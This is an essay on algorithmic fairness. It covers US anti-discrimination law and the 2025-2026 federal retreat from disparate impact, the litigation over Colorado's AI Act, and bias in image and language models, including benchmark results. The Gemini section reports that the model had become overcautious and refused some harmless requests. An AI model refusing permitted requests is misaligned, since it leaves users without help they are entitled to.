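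A less famous provision, enacted in 1991, may matter more for employers. It bans adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering test results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's score counts as a test result, which seems likely, the ban rules out a lower cut-off for women, the adjustable score correction designed by Zehlike and colleagues, recalibration by group, and the lottery that Hardt and colleagues use to reach equalized odds. Choosing a bias-preserving metric therefore doesn't protect an employer that enforces the metric by treating men's and women's scores differently.

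### When correction is affirmative action

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), expected courts to treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". Courts in the admissions cases had already been hostile to fixed numerical weights for race, and a fairness adjustment usually is one. Ho and Xiang saw a better legal basis in government-contract cases, which allow numerical remedies if a public body has strong evidence of its own role in past discrimination. The size of the correction must match that role. Under this approach, a hiring firm could correct for the 100 suitable women its recruiters rejected, giving women 356 places, but not for differences in schooling that it had no part in.

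This approach survives *Students for Fair Admissions* in principle, but it requires evidence that few organisations have. It also assumes that the correction is a preference that needs justification. Pauline Kim objects to that assumption in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). Kim argues that building a model involves many choices, and nobody is entitled to the model the firm would have built if it had ignored race. Kim would therefore ask first whether a particular step discriminates against anyone. Checking labels for prejudice, collecting better data or dropping a misleading feature generally does not, even if the developer has race in mind. But separate cut-offs can change a person's result solely because of their group, so they need the special justification that affirmative action requires.

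In 1999, an appeals court accepted reasoning like Kim's. Nassau County, New York, had chosen which parts of a police exam to count, in part to reduce the exam's impact on minority applicants, but it scored everyone the same way.

Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), would allow a model to use a protected attribute in some ways. She argues that the law does not treat every use of a racial classification as disparate treatment, and that a model may use race to determine which other facts are informative about a person. In hiring, a career break might predict poor performance among men but not among women, and a model given applicants' sex could ignore the break for women. This would make the prediction more accurate without adding points for being a woman. Using sex this way is still riskier than repairing labels, since two people with otherwise identical files could get different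 scores because of their sex.

Even a real preference is sometimes lawful in the United States. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the promotion of a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75, a choice that European law would probably forbid. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs, and the agency had treated sex as one factor among several. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *Johnson* and *Weber*, an earlier decision on race, still stand. A manager may therefore have more freedom to consider sex in a final decision than an engineer has to build it into a score.

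### The federal turn against disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". His order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* in the Federal Register (2025), rests on the claim that this liability practically forces employers to balance their workforces by race. It directs agencies to give enforcement low priority and the attorney general to look for grounds to override state laws that impose such liability.

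Agencies can stop enforcing a statute and rewrite their own rules, even though a president can't repeal it. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators on 15 September 2025 to close all pending charges based on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes. HR Dive (2026) reported that the Labor Department did the same in 2026, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reported that the health department followed on 24 July.

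These rules have more effect under Title VI than the EEOC's retreat has under Title VII, because individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. If the agencies don't act, nobody else can use Title VI against, say, a federally funded programme whose software underestimates Black patients' needs without anyone intending it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. Claims will need evidence of intent, such as emails, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. A credit model that learned an old disparity from its training data would rarely leave such evidence.

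The Office of Legal Counsel gave the fullest legal argument on 9 June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into decisions based on race. In its view, disparate impact is only a tool for detecting practices that probably hide intentional discrimination. It would therefore presume that aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related, require applicants to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and reject any alternative that costs more or works less well.

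The opinion's strongest support is *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court could well read Title VII the same way. But the opinion fits poorly with existing employment law. In *Griggs*, the Court struck down a high school requirement and a general test even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the risk of hidden intent was serious because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the facts, but the Court did not rest its decision on it. In 1991 Congress also required employers to prove business necessity, which is hard to reconcile with presuming it.

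The opinion does not bind courts, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that applicants can still sue. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* explains that the Title VII rule will remain unless the Supreme Court strikes it down or Congress changes it.

The EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026) reported. It also plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC aims to issue the final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone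 to the White House for review. The change would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

Defenders of disparate impact deny that it requires balancing. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the legal test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows (2026) points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law protects qualified workers of every background, and that AI tools can reject them for reasons even the employer can't explain. This is a good answer where a model copies prejudice, because the test exposes the bad label. It is a weaker answer to the government's worry about incentives, because an employer that fears a lawsuit may find it cheaper to equalise selection rates than to prove that its model measures the right thing.

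### The claim about false results

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, separate from an earlier one on language models that the government buys. The order (Federal Register, 2025) singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", claiming that the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal treatment or impact. It set up a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs", and told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides those laws. The order did not itself repeal any state law.

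The objection is valid against raising unsuitable women's scores to close a gap. It does not apply to separate cut-offs, which leave the scores unchanged, or to repaired labels, which make the scores more accurate. The order's phrase "truthful outputs" implies that the uncorrected output is true, but this is often wrong for a label like "was hired".

### The Colorado dispute

Colorado passed the law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and education (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unequal treatment and unequal impact. Developers had to disclose known risks, and deployers had to assess their systems'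 effects and tell people when a system was involved in a decision. Legislators later postponed the law until 30 June 2026.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, and attorney general, Phil Weiser, were themselves uneasy about the law. Both worried about a patchwork of state rules, and Polis hoped for a better bill in 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). But Weiser told reporters that the state would challenge the December order in court, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025).

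On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued to block the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises xAI's six constitutional claims, including that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice, that it was too vague, and that it regulated business outside Colorado.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and pressed only the equal protection argument. It argued that the law compels discrimination because deployers must watch for disparities and fear liability when they find them. They will therefore adjust their systems until outcomes match across demographic groups, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* adds that the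 department considers this intentional discrimination in "zero-sum" settings such as hiring, where selecting one person means rejecting another.

Colorado has not yet had to answer this argument in court, but it has a reasonable reply. The law required reasonable care, not equal selection rates, and a firm can take care by fixing its labels. If the hiring firm did so and then drew lots among suitable people, the 56 men who lost places would be men who had gained them through the recruiters' prejudice. In a zero-sum setting, somebody always loses from a correction, but not necessarily because of their sex. The government's argument is stronger against firms that simply force the selection rates together, and the law's vague duty may encourage that because firms can't tell what else would be enough.

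The department also argued that the law authorises discrimination, because it exempted systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) called this a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms. The full wording is narrower, covering systems whose sole purpose is "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for those ends. Advertising a job to more women would easily qualify, but choosing women over equally suitable men from an existing pool would not obviously do so. Still, "participant pool" is loose enough that a college or training programme could claim it covers admission, and the equal protection objection would then be serious after *Students for Fair Admissions*.

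On 27 April the court barred Weiser from starting investigations or enforcement under the law, or under any replacement passed in that session, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final rules. In May the legislature repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, on automated decision-making technology, so xAI may have to amend its complaint to challenge the new law.

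On 26 October, the attorney general's department held a hearing on draft rules. The privacy group EPIC, which commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the draft a positive step but objected that many provisions would let deployers avoid responsibility for harm. As of mid-November, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no injunction request and no ruling on whether either law is constitutional.

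### Which corrections each argument reaches

The hiring firm could repair its labels by having a panel reassess old applicants without knowing their sex. It could set a lower cut-off for women. Or it could train many models and, from several that are about equally accurate, use the one with the smallest gap between men and women. Lawyers call this last method searching for a less discriminatory algorithm. The arguments against correction apply differently to these methods.

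| Argument | Repaired labels | Group thresholds | Less discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1991 ban on altering test scores | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| *Ricci* | Probably allowed before use | Discrimination without strong evidence of liability | Probably allowed before use |
| Kim's test | Not affirmative action | Affirmative action | Usually not affirmative action |
| Office of Legal Counsel | Hard to object to if the aim is accuracy | Discrimination | Discrimination if the aim is racial balance |
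| "False results" | Makes results truer | Changes decisions, not scores | No objection if accuracy is equal |
| Attack on Colorado's exemption | Does not apply | Applies if the exemption covers selection | Applies only if the exemption covers selection |

The sharpest disagreement is over the search for a less discriminatory model. Suppose two models are equally good at finding suitable people, and a firm picks the one that selects 340 women rather than the one that selects 300, then applies it to everyone with the same cut-off. Kim would see no discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it cites a court that extended the logic of *Ricci* to sex. But its position on neutral steps relies partly on a dissent that Justice Samuel Alito wrote when the Supreme Court declined to review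 a lower court's decision upholding a school's race-neutral admissions policy.

Under the opinion's third step, refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact is evidence of discrimination. Yet an employer that adopts the alternative because it has less impact seems to have the forbidden purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel doesn't explain how an employer could avoid both problems. A firm that wants to reduce this risk should be able to show that it changed the model because the old one measured suitability for the job badly, and the panel's findings about the 100 suitable women would be its best evidence.

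## Language and image models: copying or correcting the world in the data

The perfect-classifier test, which checks whether a model that reproduces every label would satisfy a metric, doesn't directly apply to open-ended requests. A firm can check its hiring model against a label for each applicant, but a request for a picture of a nurse has no label, because thousands of different pictures would be good answers. The test still works when a language model sorts job applications or answers a question with one right answer. For open-ended requests, somebody first has to decide what the outputs should match.

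### Three standards for a picture of a nurse

The pictures could match the training data, the actual population or a chosen ideal. Suppose 95% of the training pictures captioned "nurse" show a woman, 88% of the country's nurses are women, and the developer wants men and women to appear equally often. Suppose also that the tool returns four pictures at a time.

| Standard | Women in 100 pictures | Chance that all four pictures show women |
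|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95 | 81% |
| Actual population | 88 | 60% |
| Chosen ideal | 50 | 6% |

The closest equivalent to a perfect classifier here is a model whose pictures match the training data in every proportion. That model fails the other two standards, so by analogy both are bias-transforming. Moving from 95 women to 88 corrects an unrepresentative sample, much as repairing prejudiced labels does, but moving from 88 to 50 departs from the actual share of nurses who are women, so it needs a separate justification.

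A model can also fail all three standards. If it always produced the most likely picture, all 100 nurses would be women, a higher share than even in the training data.

"The actual population" is ambiguous too, since the share of men in nursing varies by country and decade. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that its DALL-E 2 image model would better reflect the diversity of the world's population when a user asked for a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. Women are about half of the world's population but far fewer than half of its firefighters, so images of firefighters that matched the world's population would show a larger share of women than the occupation has.

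### Removing gender from word embeddings

Researchers ran into this problem before image generators existed. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured how much closer the names of 50 occupations were to female words than to male ones in a word embedding. This measure correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in each occupation in the United States, so for occupations, copying the text came close to copying the population. But the same embedding placed European American names closer to pleasant words than it placed African American names, and that difference doesn't correspond to any fact about the population.

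Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried to remove such associations. They used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction, g, and subtracted it from every word that they thought should be neutral:

new vector = w − (w · g)g

Here w is the word's old vector and w · g is how far it points in the gender direction. The method removes the gender component from "nurse" but leaves it in "grandmother", which is female by definition. It applies a chosen ideal in which occupations have no gender. The share of automatically generated analogies that people judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%.

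Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the bias remained in the corrected word vectors. They sorted the vectors of the 1,000 words that had been most strongly male or female into two clusters, without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender leaning 92.5% of the time. "Nurse" was no longer close to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Deleting sex from the hiring files fails for the same reason, because other details in the files still correlate with sex.

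### The Gemini pictures

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that the app had produced racially diverse groups when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and had added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained what had happened. Google's users come from all over the world, so the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when somebody asked for football players or a person walking a dog. The tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

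Google had, in effect, applied a chosen ideal to requests that had a factual answer. It kept the ideal for other requests. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for football players may still want a range of people, while those who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. This division is sensible, but it does not settle what mix of men and women to show when a user asks for nurses, because a set of 95 women and five men is also a range.

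Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much instructions to show diverse people reduce the historical accuracy of generated pictures. They compiled 756 entries on groups of people in historical events, 600 of them about race, and asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion for pictures of each group with and without such an instruction. Software classified the faces into seven racial categories, and a picture scored a point for each category it correctly included or left out.

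DALL-E 3 got 65% of these points without a diversity instruction and about 56% with one. Stable Diffusion's score fell from 64% to about 60%. Even without an instruction, DALL-E 3's pictures showed on average 1.3 more racial groups than had actually taken part, although mistakes by the face classifier may explain some of that. With an instruction, they showed about two extra groups. Wan and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 11% across their tests. However, one row of their gender results for DALL-E 3 is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, probably because of a copying error, so the racial results are safer to rely on.

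They also had a language model look up on Wikipedia who had taken part in the event and add this to the request before DALL-E 3 drew the image. This raised accuracy on race to 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction. A developer can therefore ask for diversity in general and still depict history accurately, if the system checks whether a request has a factual answer.

### Difference awareness

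Telling a model to treat groups alike can also produce false answers. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) describe a Claude model that said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women. They call the ability to recognise when groups should be treated differently "difference awareness". Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 were built on the idea that a fair model treats groups alike.

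Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them alike. The third option is correct for half of the questions in each set. Four sets are descriptive, with questions about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One question is which group there should be a greater effort to recruit as management analysts, Black or white Americans, and another is who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

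Wang and colleagues deliberately left out a third type of question, common in older benchmarks, that does not specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. An example is asking a model to complete "The woman worked as". A request for a picture of a nurse is unclear in the same way.

They calculate two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
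- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct distinctions, divided by the same number plus the distinctions the model draws where it should draw none.

Guessing gives about 33% on the tests of both difference awareness and contextual awareness. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95% on older fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on these. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

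The researchers then added common debiasing prompts, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". On the three larger models they tested, difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. Some factual answers also got worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

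A wrong factual answer is a clear failure, but a low normative score may only show that the model's answers reflect different values from the benchmark's. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably reject the answer that employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts. Wang and colleagues accept that people hold different values and advise against averaging the eight sets into one score.

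### Results on newer models

Newer models are still easy to push in either direction. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the normative questions. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right about affirmative action. The second column follows from the overall accuracy they report.

| Prompt | Right when groups should differ | Right when groups should be treated alike | Overall |
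|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 77% | 44% | 60% |
| Asked again, usually with a request to avoid bias | 25% | 91% | 58% |
| Two steps | 90% | 14% | 52% |

In the two-step method, the model first answers whether group membership matters and then answers the question itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the higher scores in the first column that models can identify relevant differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. The second column makes this less convincing for GPT-5.6 Luna, which answered in the first step that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, when it mattered in only half. The prompts mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can move the shortcut to the first step instead of removing it. The method worked better for GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, whose overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%.

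The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so they might do better in ordinary use. The layout of a question also affects the results. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 formats, which differed only in how they presented the options and in whether the answer or the reasons came first. For a typical model and question set, the format explained about 90% of the variation in difference awareness, and rerunning the same prompt explained the rest. The ranking of the models also changed with the format, so small differences between them mean little. But layout can't explain GPT-5.6 Luna's fall from 77% to 25%, since the options looked the same both times.

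### The federal order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order about the language models that federal agencies buy. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It blames diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles:

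- Truth-seeking: the model answers requests for factual information truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy and acknowledges uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: developers do not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The first principle settles the case of the Founding Fathers, and few people would dispute the result. It doesn't settle the case of the nurse, because someone who asks for a picture of a nurse isn't asking for a fact. Under the second principle, a hidden rule that half of all nurses must be men would probably count as an ideological judgment, but a developer that published the rule might still comply with the principle.

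A model that shows 95 women because its training pictures did is also inaccurate, but neither principle clearly covers it. Like the later order against state laws such as Colorado's, this order attributes distortion to the correction and barely addresses the data. Wang and colleagues' tests show that instructions to ignore group differences can also make a model's factual answers false. An agency that cares about truth would have to check for both kinds of error.

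Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, is the White House budget office's memo telling agencies how to apply the order. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests or for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The order covers only language models, even though its first example is about images, so the memo asks agencies to apply the guidance to image generators where practicable. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

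Developers complained that the principles were vague. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of "ideological dogmas". The law firm Baker Botts warned that the government might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideological content, even though state laws increasingly require such tests. The trade group ACT (2026) asked the GSA to make clear that the principles did not cover the choices about training data that every developer has to make. That request is reasonable, because choosing which pictures of nurses to collect affects how many of them show men.

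The GSA backed down on much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the version that took effect on 19 October 2026 drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government can still test the models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time. The Pentagon kept both principles. In a memo of 20 October, it supplied contract templates and told buyers that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

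### Arguments for each standard

Matching the training data is easiest to justify in research. Somebody who studies how the internet portrays nurses needs a model that reproduces that portrayal, including its stereotypes. Matching is hard to justify as a general default, because the data reflect what people happened to photograph and upload, and what the developer chose to keep. Errors can also accumulate when later models train on the outputs of earlier ones.

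There is a stronger case for matching the population, because it ties the model to facts that other people can check. This is clearly right for history and statistics. But a picture of one nurse isn't a claim about nurses in general, so a picture of a man is not false. Even if a model matched the population exactly, all four pictures in a set would show women 60% of the time, and a boy who saw them might reasonably conclude that nursing was not for him.

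The main argument for having image models depict an ideal is that pictures may affect which jobs people can imagine themselves doing, and a developer whose tool makes millions of them has some responsibility for the effect. But nobody elected the developer, and people disagree about the ideal. Equal numbers can also hide a real inequality. A journalist who wants to illustrate how few women run large companies would get a misleading picture from a model that always showed as many women as men.

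For requests with a factual answer, accuracy should therefore take priority. For other requests, the developer can leave more of the choice to the user. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify the doctor's sex. A translation tool can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" and let the user pick. An image tool could likewise offer a man and a woman when a request doesn't specify the person's sex. It would be harder to do the same for race, age and disability at once, so the developer would still have to choose a default for those.
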